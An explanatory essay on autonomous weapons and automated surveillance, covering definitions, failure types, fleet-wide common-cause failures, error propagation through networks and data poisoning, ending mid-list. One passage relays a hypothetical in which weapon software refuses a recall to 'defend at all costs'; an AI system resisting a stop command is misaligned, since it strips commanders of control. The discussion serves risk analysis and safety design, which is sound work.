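# Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance systems: how failures could spread nationally or globally

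## What these systems are and what counts as a failure

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An automated surveillance system uses sensors and software to identify, track or score people or objects without a person examining each case first. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions that need a person's approval. All three can share the same parts (a camera, a model that recognises what the camera sees, a data link), and they differ mainly in what happens after the software flags something. The surveillance system stores the match or raises an alert, the decision-support system sends an officer a proposal, and the autonomous weapon fires. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who switched the weapon on may not know exactly what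 it will hit, or when or where.

### From sensor to strike

Attacking a tank behind a front line can involve four steps, and software can play a part in each. The first is to find the tank in drone footage. An analyst can watch the screen, or detection software can mark every moving object. The second is to classify the object. An analyst would use judgement, while a recognition model compares the object's shape with what it learned from its training examples and returns a label with a score, such as "tank, 91 per cent". The third is to decide whether to attack this tank now, given what is next to it. The law of armed conflict requires the attacker to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Software can rank the tank against other candidates for a commander, or it can release a weapon at anything that scores above a threshold the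 commander set hours earlier. The fourth is to get the weapon to the tank, and guidance software can steer it there after the radio link is lost.

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. Software can carry out nearly all of them without the weapon counting as autonomous under U.S. policy. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive on such weapons, has a separate category for "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify targets, rank them, time the shot and home in, leaving only the choice of target to the operator.

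Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows how little that remaining act can involve. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while each drone could correct its flight path after losing the signal, use onboard computer vision to prioritise targets, and detonate on its own.

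### The definitions on five cases

A camera network with face recognition is easy to classify as an automated surveillance system because it carries no weapon. The Pentagon's directive does not cover unarmed platforms. But the network can become the first step in a kill chain, without any change to the cameras, if someone forwards its matches to an armed unit.

A system that produces a list of suspects for a strike cell (the staff who plan and order attacks) is a decision-support system. The Romanian outlet Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) classifies Lavender and The Gospel this way, rather than as autonomous weapons. By journalists' accounts, these Israeli military tools helped to generate lists of people and choose military objectives in Gaza. The classification depends on a person really examining each name. Prompt Media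 also relays the worry that operators come to approve the software's recommendations automatically, which would make human approval a formality.

A ship's close-in defence gun shoots down incoming missiles in the few seconds before they hit. Once the crew switches it on, it finds and fires at whatever matches its criteria, though the crew can stop it. It is therefore an autonomous weapon under the plain wording of the definition. The Pentagon classes it as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon and exempts it from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided it defends a crewed platform against objects and not people.

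A landmine fits the definition only in part. Nobody approves the explosion, but the mine does not select its target, since it responds to weight regardless of what the weight belongs to. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classes mines, like toasters, as "automatic" devices, which react to a simple threshold. The Pentagon excludes mines by name. Mines also have their own protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which 128 states, deciding by consensus, are discussing autonomous weapons. The boundary is less firm than these exclusions suggest. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a description that closely fits anti-personnel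 mines.

Loitering munitions are the hardest to classify. These are drones with warheads that circle over an area until they dive on a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, hunts for enemy radar emissions and attacks the source, so Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. A human pilot controlled early versions of the Switchblade 600 until the final dive, which makes them semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones don't fit neatly into either category. They can reportedly carry out the whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

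### Why states still dispute the term

The United States has held that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how it is used. Its *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the CCW talks, gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if it is fired at one tank that the operator has identified, but autonomous if it is sent to loiter over an area and find a tank for itself.

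The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts took a different approach from the Pentagon in September 2026. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair explained for the record how states should read the revised paragraph. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. On that reading, a drone like the Altius would seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if its crew approves every shot. The two approaches overlap, because the Pentagon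 also sends a weapon with both modes to senior review. But the Pentagon's test is whether the autonomous mode is *intended*, so it doesn't cover a capability that nobody intends to use.

It is also hard to say how much an operator can leave open and still have chosen the target. The Pentagon accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group" but rejects a general class, such as one model of tank. The chair of the expert group drew nearly the same distinction, which quickly becomes unclear in practice. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the swarm searches for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it comes close to selecting targets itself, which the rule reserves for a person, although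 a person did select the formation.

Part of the dispute over definitions concerns single words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which covers the talks of September 2025, lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among the states that insist on the word "lethal". The word may matter less than the dispute suggests, because the December draft expressly covered systems that only injure people or destroy objects. The Pentagon dropped the word "human" from its own definition. The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, described weapons that need no further intervention by "a human operator", and the 2023 version changed this to "an operator". The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) finds no change of substance, because the Pentagon's directive defines an operator as a person.

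A state that expects a definition to lead to rules has a reason to keep its own weapons outside it. In 2025, France and others argued that including a system in the definition does not mean prohibiting it. The reservations suggest that states still expect rules to follow. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the characterisation is merely descriptive, and the December draft left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later. Campaigners describe these weapons differently. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) refers to weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input", which emphasises what triggers the attack and does not mention an operator.

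### How much control a person keeps

Scharre distinguishes three levels of human control over machines. With a human *in* the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops until the operator approves the next step. With a human *on* the loop, it continues unless the operator intervenes. With a human *out of* the loop, the operator can neither supervise the machine nor intervene before the harm occurs. For example, the owner of a household thermostat is out of the loop while away from home and learns how it behaved only after returning.

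These levels describe the person's role in operating the machine, not how sophisticated the machine is. A crude mine works with the human out of the loop, while a very elaborate targeting program can keep the human in it. Even a person who has the means to stop a machine may not have the time. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic with an inattentive driver, who has a steering wheel but too little time to use it, and so has only the illusion of control. At walking pace, an attentive driver might use the same wheel to prevent a disaster. The relevant measure for a weapon is therefore the time between when it starts to go wrong and when someone can correct it, because a longer delay allows it to do more harm.

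### Fixed systems and systems that learn in use

Most modern recognition software learns from examples, usually only before it is deployed. Engineers train a model on a large set of examples, freeze it, and install the frozen copy, which applies the same learned patterns to all its input until someone replaces it. A system can also learn after deployment, changing its own behaviour based on data it gathers in use, as a "learning thermostat" adjusts to a household's habits. Both kinds of system can behave unexpectedly in situations their operators never tested, but one that learns in use can also do so in a situation it handled correctly a month earlier.

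The limited public evidence suggests that these weapons do not change their own targeting models in the field. Just Security describes the Altius, the Switchblade and Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets under radio jamming, but it does not report that any of them rewrites its targeting model during use. The experts' December draft included a safeguard against weapons that significantly change their mission parameters through "real-time machine learning", but it named no weapon in service that does so. Secrecy limits what can be concluded from this evidence, because militaries have little reason to publish how their software updates itself.

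A fleet of weapons that do not learn by themselves can still change its behaviour overnight if people install a new version of the software. The Pentagon requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and it requires further testing of changes made after the initial operational tests.

### Kinds of failure

Scharre defines a failure as a loss of effective control, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. The Pentagon's definition covers any loss of intended function and lists causes from coding errors to jamming and decoys. Scharre and the Pentagon both worry most about unintended engagements, which are uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. Not every failure ends this way, since a gun that does not fire when it should has also failed. Failures also happen in ways that differ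 enough to need separate names.

A malfunction is a broken part or a mistake in the code. Software of any size contains mistakes. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. He says the F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even at the reduced rate it would have at least 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

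A misclassification occurs when a model runs as built but returns the wrong label. When it wrongly flags a person or object as a target or suspect, the error is a false positive. Scharre describes experiments, published in 2015, in which image-recognition networks labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The networks were old by today's standards, but they performed well on ordinary pictures. A high confidence score still does not guarantee a sensible answer, and a model can make mistakes that no human observer would make or foresee.

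Unexpected interactions arise between parts that each work on their own, or between a working system and conditions its testers did not consider. A retired Air Force general said on television, in remarks Scharre cites, that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

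In a hostile takeover, an enemy breaks into the system, feeds it false data, or exploits its predictable reactions to steer it. In 2015 two researchers showed they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of cars on the road. This category overlaps with the others, since a good decoy causes a misclassification and an intruder usually needs a coding error to get in. It differs from them because an opponent looks for the weakness and chooses when to use it.

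Deliberate misuse does not count as a failure here, because the system is working as its operator intends. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and a government can likewise use an accurate face-recognition network against its peaceful opponents. Better testing and a faster off switch would not help the victims, because the operator does not want to stop the system.

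The boundary is less clear when a commander knowingly accepts errors. The Pentagon speaks of reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero. If a commander knows that one match in ten is wrong and orders strikes on all ten, the software has worked as specified, but the strikes still kill someone nobody meant to attack. It seems right to count that death as an unintended engagement, and the decision to accept it as a human choice, not a technical fault.

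A failure's category doesn't determine how far it spreads. A jammed gun on one ship is a single failure, but one oversight disabled all eight F-22s when they crossed the International Date Line on the same flight. When does a failure in an autonomous weapon or surveillance system stay local, and when does it lead to many failures across a country or between countries?

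## How much damage one flaw can do in one weapon and in a whole fleet

Whether a failure stays local depends partly on how much harm one weapon can do and partly on how many other weapons have the same flaw. Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a failing system could do before a person stops it or it runs out of ammunition or fuel. The aggregate damage potential is the combined damage potential of all systems of one type operating at the same time. Neither term accounts for how likely a failure is, so a weapon that almost never fails can still have a very high damage potential.

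### What determines the damage from one weapon

A weapon's damage potential depends first on its inherent hazard, meaning the harm it can do by performing its task wrongly, given its armament and targets. Scharre considers a weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs more hazardous than one with a taser, and one that looks for people more dangerous to civilians than one that looks only for tanks or radars. Damage potential also depends on the time from failure to correction, which includes any delay in the data link and the time an operator needs to notice the failure and decide what to do. The faster the weapon attacks, the more it can hit in that time, up to the limit of its ammunition. Its geographic reach affects how many wrong targets it comes across.

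A simplified formula, which is an illustration and not taken from Scharre's work, shows how these quantities combine:

wrongful attacks per weapon = the smaller of *m* and *r* × *T*

Here *m* is the number of shots the weapon carries, *r* is the number of wrongful attacks it makes per hour after it starts to fail, and *T* is the number of hours until someone stops it or its fuel runs out. Suppose a drone with four missiles attacks a wrong target every half hour. If its operator needs one hour to stop it, it makes two wrongful attacks. If nobody can reach it for eight hours, *r* × *T* is 16, but the drone makes only four attacks because it has only four missiles. An operator who intervenes after the second hour cannot prevent any of them. The damage from one weapon is the number of wrongful attacks multiplied by the harm per attack, and the damage from the fleet is that figure multiplied by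 the number of affected weapons.

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and targeting algorithm. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions, and the Harpy, a loitering munition, already exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base. Suppose the algorithm has a flaw that makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

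| Weapon | What the operator decides | Search | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | To fire at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes, narrow view | One per launch |
| Harpy | To launch into an area | Over 2.5 hours, wide area | One per launch |
| Semi-autonomous drone | To approve each target | Wide area | One per approval |
| Fully autonomous drone | To launch into an area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, up to thousands of miles | As many as its missiles allow |

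The HARM and the Harpy each carry one warhead, but the Harpy is much more likely to find a wrong target. Suppose, again for illustration, that the faulty sensor comes across an object it mistakes for a target once every two and a half hours on average. If these encounters happen at random, a Harpy has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one during its flight, and a HARM has about a 3 per cent chance during its much shorter flight. The HARM's narrower view would lower its chance further. Operators can stop firing either weapon after the first mistake, but may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air.

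The semi-autonomous drone can also search a wide area, but when it finds a possible radar, it sends the data to an operator, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings, and waits for approval. If the operator approves a wrong target, the drone fires one missile at it, and the operator can then refuse further requests. The fully autonomous drone keeps attacking until it has no missiles left. A wide search gives a weapon a high damage potential only when it is combined with several missiles and no approval between attacks.

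An operator who fires a HARM at a particular radar can also check whether that radar stands among houses, while one who launches a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general. Even a flawless algorithm could therefore lead the Harpy to a radar that its operator would have spared.

A failing weapon can cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a United Nations disarmament researcher, with comparing an armed machine that ignores commands to a mad guard dog. Troops would have to treat the area around it like a minefield, and that area could move with the machine.

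### What changes when a thousand weapons share a flaw

Copies of a program contain the same errors, so Scharre wants militaries to consider all weapons of one type together. Suppose a military flies 1,000 identical drones on every mission, and each drone has a 0.001 chance of failing during the mission. On average, one drone fails per mission whether or not the failures are linked, but the worst case is very different if they are.

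If 1,000 drones each have a 0.001 chance of failing on a mission, and each fails for its own reasons, such as a worn part, about 37 per cent of missions have no failure and another 37 per cent have exactly one. Ten or more drones fail in roughly one mission in ten million. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.001 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that every failure comes from one flaw that all 1,000 drones share. In 99.9 per cent of missions nothing goes wrong, and in the other 0.1 per cent all the drones fail at once. If the military flies one mission a day, the chance of this happening within a year is about 31 per cent. If each drone carries four missiles, the result could be 4,000 wrongful attacks. The drones do not need to communicate with each other for this to happen.

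Most real fleets would fall in between. A common-cause failure occurs when many units fail together because they share a flaw, a data source or a supplier. The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate its effect, using β for the share of a unit's failures that have a common cause. The model assumes that such a cause disables every unit. If β is 10 per cent, the chance of a shared failure per mission is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, so all 1,000 drones fail together once in 10,000 missions on average. Isolated failures still average about 0.9 per mission. At one mission a day, the chance of at least one fleet-wide failure over ten years is about 31 per cent.

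Even a small β greatly raises the chance that every unit fails. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes that applies the model to data centres, gives an example of ten units, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. Without common causes, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. With a β of 1 per cent, it rises to about 10⁻⁴, ten thousand trillion times higher. Adding backup units then does little good, because the common cause disables them too.

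The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every unit, which is often too pessimistic. A handbook from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a model in which some units can keep working. For three components, it keeps β and adds a second number, γ, the chance that a shared failure that has hit two of them also hits the third. If γ is 50 per cent, all three fail together half as often as in the beta-factor model.

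A flaw shared by a whole fleet of drones will probably make only some of them fail at any one time, because drones with identical software fail together only if they meet the same trigger at the same time. A drone that mistakes one kind of farm vehicle for a radar truck will do so only where it meets such a vehicle. The other 999 drones in a fleet of 1,000 have the same flaw but may never show it. The eight F-22s failed together because they all met their trigger at once. An enemy who discovers a trigger can expose drones to it across a whole front, for instance with decoys. Many drones can also meet a trigger at once without anyone planning it. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that a model can become less accurate as a conflict goes on, for example because soldiers change their uniforms, though they do not measure the effect.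 Every drone using the same model without updates would face the new uniforms at about the same time.

The failure chance of 0.001 is invented, and militaries would find it hard to measure the real one. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the 1986 Challenger accident that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle as high as 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers were closer. If estimates for the drones differed as widely, the expected frequency of a fleet-wide failure would also differ by a factor of 1,000.

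An accurate failure rate can also mislead policymakers if they don't consider how often a weapon will be used. They might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a weapon attacks its own side each time it comes near friendly forces. A major campaign can involve millions of such encounters, and each million would produce 100 attacks on friendly forces on average.

### Design choices that limit the damage

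The people who design and deploy a weapon can change most of these quantities, but each change has a military drawback. They can lower the inherent hazard by restricting the weapon to certain targets, such as radars, and reduce the number of wrong objects it meets by setting a boundary on the map that it may not cross. Real targets of another type or outside the boundary then escape. Loading fewer missiles lowers *m*, but the military needs more flights to destroy the same number of targets. If it buys more drones to make up for this, the fleet can still make just as many wrongful attacks in total. For example, 4,000 drones with one missile each can make as many as 1,000 drones with four.

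Requiring approval for each attack does more to limit the damage, because the operator can intervene before the next shot. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a stock market, which halts trading when prices fall too quickly. The operator no longer serves that purpose if approval has become a formality. Approval also takes time, and a large salvo could overwhelm the crew. For that reason, at least 30 countries, by Scharre's count in 2016, had air, rocket and missile defences with a mode that fires without waiting for a person. Approval also needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Scharre thinks capable militaries could often maintain a short-range link to someone in a nearby vehicle. Sending an image of the target and receiving a yes or no takes relatively little bandwidth.

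A self-deactivation timer shortens *T* without needing a link. If the drone with four missiles switched itself off half an hour after it began to fail, it would make one wrongful attack instead of four. In practice, the timer has to start at launch because nobody knows in advance when a failure will begin. A short limit therefore also shuts down working drones, perhaps just before the enemy arrives. If all the drones use the same timer software, one bug can disable all the timers at once.

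Designers also have to decide what a supervised weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre distinguishes three rules:

- **Fail-safe:** the weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it may also use limited force to defend itself.
- **Fail-deadly:** it may attack new targets that it finds on its own.

One jammer can cut off every drone in an area from its operators, so the rule for what drones do when they lose contact affects many of them at once. If the rule is fail-deadly, a whole group of supervised drones could become fully autonomous in the same minute. The enemy could use the same jammer on fail-safe drones to stop them from attacking anything new or shooting back.

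A remote off switch for the entire fleet offers limited protection because the switch is itself a part that every weapon shares. Crews of today's supervised defences usually sit on the same ship, vehicle or base as the weapon, with a wired connection and the ability to disable the weapon by hand. Remote operators have to rely on software, and Scharre warns that an intruder might both cause wrongful attacks and prevent the operators from regaining control.

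How much the switch helps depends on whether it fails for the same reason as the drones. Suppose it fails one time in 100. If its failures are unrelated to the drones' shared flaw, the fleet-wide failure expected once in 10,000 missions would go unchecked once in a million missions. If the same intrusion causes both failures, the switch is no help. An enemy who seizes the switch could also turn off a working fleet during a battle. Operators could cut the communications link to keep intruders out, but malware can still enter during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive, and the operators would then have no way to correct the weapon.

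Colijn and Podar also raise the possibility that a weapon's software could resist a command to stop. In their scenario, commanders try to recall a unit as a crisis eases, but it stays because the recall conflicts with its objective to "defend at all costs". They give no example of a weapon that has done this. If one did, a switch that sends the weapon a command would be useless, but one that cuts its power might still work.

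A military can reduce the number of weapons that fail together by varying their software. Suppose it divides the 1,000 drones between two independently written programs, each with a flaw that makes all the drones running it fail in 0.1 per cent of missions. At least one program then fails in about 0.2 per cent of missions, twice as often as before, but the failure normally affects 500 drones. All 1,000 fail together only once in a million missions. The average is still one failed drone per mission, and the military has to test and maintain two programs.

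Programs that look different may still share flaws. The NRC cautions that a different manufacturer does not always mean a different design. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, similar seals failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which operators would expect to back each other up. Drones from two companies could likewise contain the same camera or recognition model. Researchers can judge how independent models are better by measuring how often they make the same mistakes than by checking who made them.

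Physical separation may help too. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at nuclear plants between 1989 and 2021, the NRC linked only about 10 per cent to similar components in different reactor units. The true share could be higher, because the database records events unit by unit. The figure also mostly covers equipment such as pumps and generators. Keeping drones at separate bases, with separate maintenance crews, would stop one crew's bad habits from affecting the whole fleet, but every base would still receive the same software.

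Staged updates limit how many drones receive a new flaw at once. The military installs a new version on 50 of its 1,000 drones, watches them, and then updates the rest. Until then, the other 950 fly with whatever weakness the update was meant to fix, which could be dangerous if an enemy is already exploiting it. Staging is also poor at finding rare shared flaws. Suppose the 50 drones fly 20 missions together. If the flaw strikes each drone independently with a chance of 0.001 per flight, the military has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in those 1,000 flights. If the flaw strikes all of them together in one mission out of 1,000, the chance is only 2 per cent. Testing 500 drones over the same 20 missions would not raise that chance, because it depends on how many different occasions and conditions the drones fly in.

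### Whether people fail differently from machines

Scharre worries about fleets because identical machines repeat the same errors. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, he argues, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake, since different people often judge the same situation differently.

But soldiers do share some causes of error. They learn the same doctrine, and a headquarters can send all of them the same bad intelligence. *Common Cause Failures* includes people among the things that can fail together, for example because of incorrect training, a mistaken leader whom everyone follows, or a faulty maintenance procedure that workers repeat on every component. The notes rate errors from poor training or management as very hard to anticipate and correct, because the conditions that cause them also discourage people from preparing for them.

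Still, a person near the end of the process can sometimes catch an error made earlier. Scharre recounts an American attack on a mobile radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. An operations centre had supplied the coordinates, and an F-15E crew steered the weapon using the picture from its nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. One anecdote doesn't show how often crews do this, and a crew without a live picture could not have done it.

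The contrast between people and identical software seems right for errors of perception and weaker for errors in orders or intelligence. In the beta-factor model, β is above zero for people but probably lower than for identical software, and it rises when people get their information from the same program. Twenty officers who approve one system's proposals can all pass on the same error if they have learned to trust the system. U.S. Army investigators concluded that Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs before two missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A decision-support system can therefore lose much of the protection that differences between people provide, even if a person approves every strike.

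Fuel and ammunition limit the harm each weapon can do, and a single-use munition can hit at most one wrong target. But the total possible harm grows with the size of the fleet, and the limit holds for drones that return only if someone notices the failure before rearming them. Automated surveillance systems have no such limit, so a camera network that wrongly flags people continues to make errors at the rate *r* until someone corrects it.

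Automation may also reduce the number of mistakes. Scharre cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2015 that military robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban would therefore be premature. The U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) similarly held that autonomous weapons could reduce accidental attacks and civilian deaths if militaries design, test and use them properly, and could leave detailed records for later review. The general idea is plausible because people tire, panic and sometimes commit atrocities, while a machine with nobody aboard can wait for a better look. Scharre also accepts that precision-guided weapons have already reduced civilian casualties dramatically.

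Arkin's argument and Scharre's warning can both be right, because one concerns the total number of wrongful attacks and the other concerns how many happen at once. Suppose human crews operate 1,000 drones, and each drone makes a wrongful attack in 1 per cent of its missions, independently of the others. If each drone flies 1,000 missions, the fleet makes about 10,000 wrongful attacks. Autonomous drones with the fully shared flaw, each making one wrongful attack when the fleet fails, would make about 1,000 on average over the same period, but all on one day. Someone who wants the fewest victims in total should prefer the autonomous fleet. A commander whose own brigade might be under those drones, or a government in a tense crisis, could reasonably accept more errors in total to avoid having them all at once.

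The autonomous fleet's lower error rate also has to hold outside the test range. CNA (2017), an American defence research organisation, warned that U.S. forces already struggle to make advanced systems work together, which raises the risk of hitting their own side or civilians. It warned that autonomous systems could make this problem worse. A drone that rarely errs when tested alone could therefore err more often when it operates alongside other units.

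## How a failure could pass from one system to others

A failure can start in one system and spread to others that were working properly. Identical drones, by contrast, can fail together without any contact because each already contains the same flaw. A failure could spread through the data that a force's sensors and weapons share, through what they learn from each other, through an intruder in a common network, or through the reactions of an enemy's machines. The theory about these routes comes mostly from nuclear power, policing and nuclear strategy, so applying it to autonomous weapons involves some guesswork.

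### False data inside one force

Suppose a radar mistakes a flock of birds for an incoming missile. If every missile battery relies on its own radar, one battery may fire at the birds. In a networked force, software merges reports from many sensors into a shared picture, in which each object is a "track" with a position, a speed and a label. The radar's mistake becomes a track labelled "missile", the network sends it to every battery in range, and each battery set to fire automatically treats it as a target. Crews elsewhere see the track and may think a second sensor has detected the missile, although the track comes from the same radar.

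According to Scharre, a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, started the events that led an American Patriot battery to shoot down a U.S. Navy fighter over Iraq in 2003. If a network had sent the same track to a dozen batteries in automatic mode, all of them might have launched.

The error can spread this way only if the batteries accept tracks they haven't checked with their own sensors, have permission to fire on them, and fire before anyone notices the mistake. A military can prevent this by requiring a match from a different kind of sensor or a person's approval before firing, but either check takes time, and a real missile may arrive before it is complete.

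It also helps if the network passes on what a sensor measured as well as what the software concluded. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that the system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" when it had only measured a flash. The word "flash" would have given the next person a reason to check, though checking would have added a step.

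### Normal accidents and the organisations that avoid them

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will sooner or later have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways that operators don't expect and may not be able to see, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

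Scharre's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As he retells it, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

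Perrow also thought that organisations cannot manage complexity and tight coupling at once. As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise the dilemma in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, central control makes a system simpler but couples it more tightly, while local control loosens the coupling but adds complexity. Letting each air-defence battery decide for itself would limit how far a false track could spread, but crews would find it harder to know what the others were about to shoot at.

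Other researchers replied that some organisations run very hazardous technology for long periods with hardly any accidents. According to *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied the operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, train constantly, keep backups and watch for small signs of trouble. They handle Perrow's dilemma by setting goals and attitudes centrally while letting the people on the spot make decisions.

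Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared high reliability theory and Charles Perrow's normal accident theory with the history of American nuclear weapons, which seemed to favor high reliability theory. Sagan found many close calls behind the good record and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. But safeguards or luck kept each close call from becoming a nuclear war, so the same history also gives some support to high reliability theory.

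Part of the disagreement is about time. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories, and objected that an inevitable accident may not matter in practice if it is likely to come long after the system has been retired. For example, if a weapons network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, the chance over 30 years of service is about 0.3 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the chance over 30 years is about 26 per cent. Perrow's theory is compatible with both figures, so a defence ministry can use it to help identify dangerous designs but not to estimate how dangerous a particular one is.

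Shrivastava and colleagues add that reliable organisations can slowly become less reliable. In quiet times, people take shortcuts around the written procedure, and nothing bad happens. When an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, they are no longer prepared. A crew that has approved a thousand correct alerts could easily drift like this.

John Borrie, the UN disarmament researcher, brought these ideas into the debate about autonomous weapons in a 2014 conference talk on catastrophic accidents in complex systems. Scharre develops the same argument and stresses that weapons, unlike nuclear plants, face an enemy trying to make them fail. The enemy also makes high reliability harder to achieve in war. Carrier crews can rehearse the same landing thousands of times, but an air-defence crew may meet an enemy's new decoy for the first time in battle. *Robust Artificial Intelligence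 and Robust Human Organizations* lists skilled improvisation among the habits of reliable organisations, and a crew can improvise only if the weapon leaves it enough time.

Perrow's theory doesn't cover every disaster. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow attributed some to serious managerial failures and did not consider them inevitable. The theory applies best to a force whose weapons fire automatically on shared tracks. A force is less tightly coupled if each of its batteries can check a track and wait before firing, even if it uses the same radars.

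### Lessons that units share

Weapons that learn after deployment could also spread mistakes through a shared model. A drone might mistake a tractor for a radar truck, attack it, record the attack as a success, and send that record to the shared model. The model would then become slightly more likely to label tractors as radar trucks, as would every drone that downloaded it. An enemy could cause the same problem deliberately by manipulating the data the model learns from, which is called data poisoning. Weapons in service do not appear to learn in this way.

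If one drone in a thousand learns to mislabel tractors, the mistake won't necessarily spread to the rest. If the other 999 often see tractors and label them correctly, their data will probably outweigh it. The danger is greater with objects that few drones have encountered, because little other data contradicts the mistake. For the mistake to spread, it must also reach the fleet without being caught in testing. Militaries can prevent this by freezing the models in the field, checking new data against a source other than the drones, and keeping an older version to return to.

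Learning systems can go wrong without any bad data. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem called "bursting" in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run a machine. When the machine runs smoothly for a long time, the controller receives too little varied data to keep its settings accurate. The settings drift until the machine suddenly oscillates. The oscillation gives the controller enough data to correct itself, and the machine becomes stable again. A weapon that had learned through months of quiet patrols could have a similar problem, and it might fire before it corrected itself.

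### The urn model of police patrols

A learning system can also confirm its own mistakes by deciding where to collect data. Predictive policing software, which uses crime records to decide where to send officers, is the best-studied case. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) modelled it with an urn of coloured balls, where red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in neighbourhood B. Each day the model draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of that colour.

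The basic model makes four assumptions:

- The choice of neighbourhood depends only on the current records.
- The software keeps a count of crimes and no other information.
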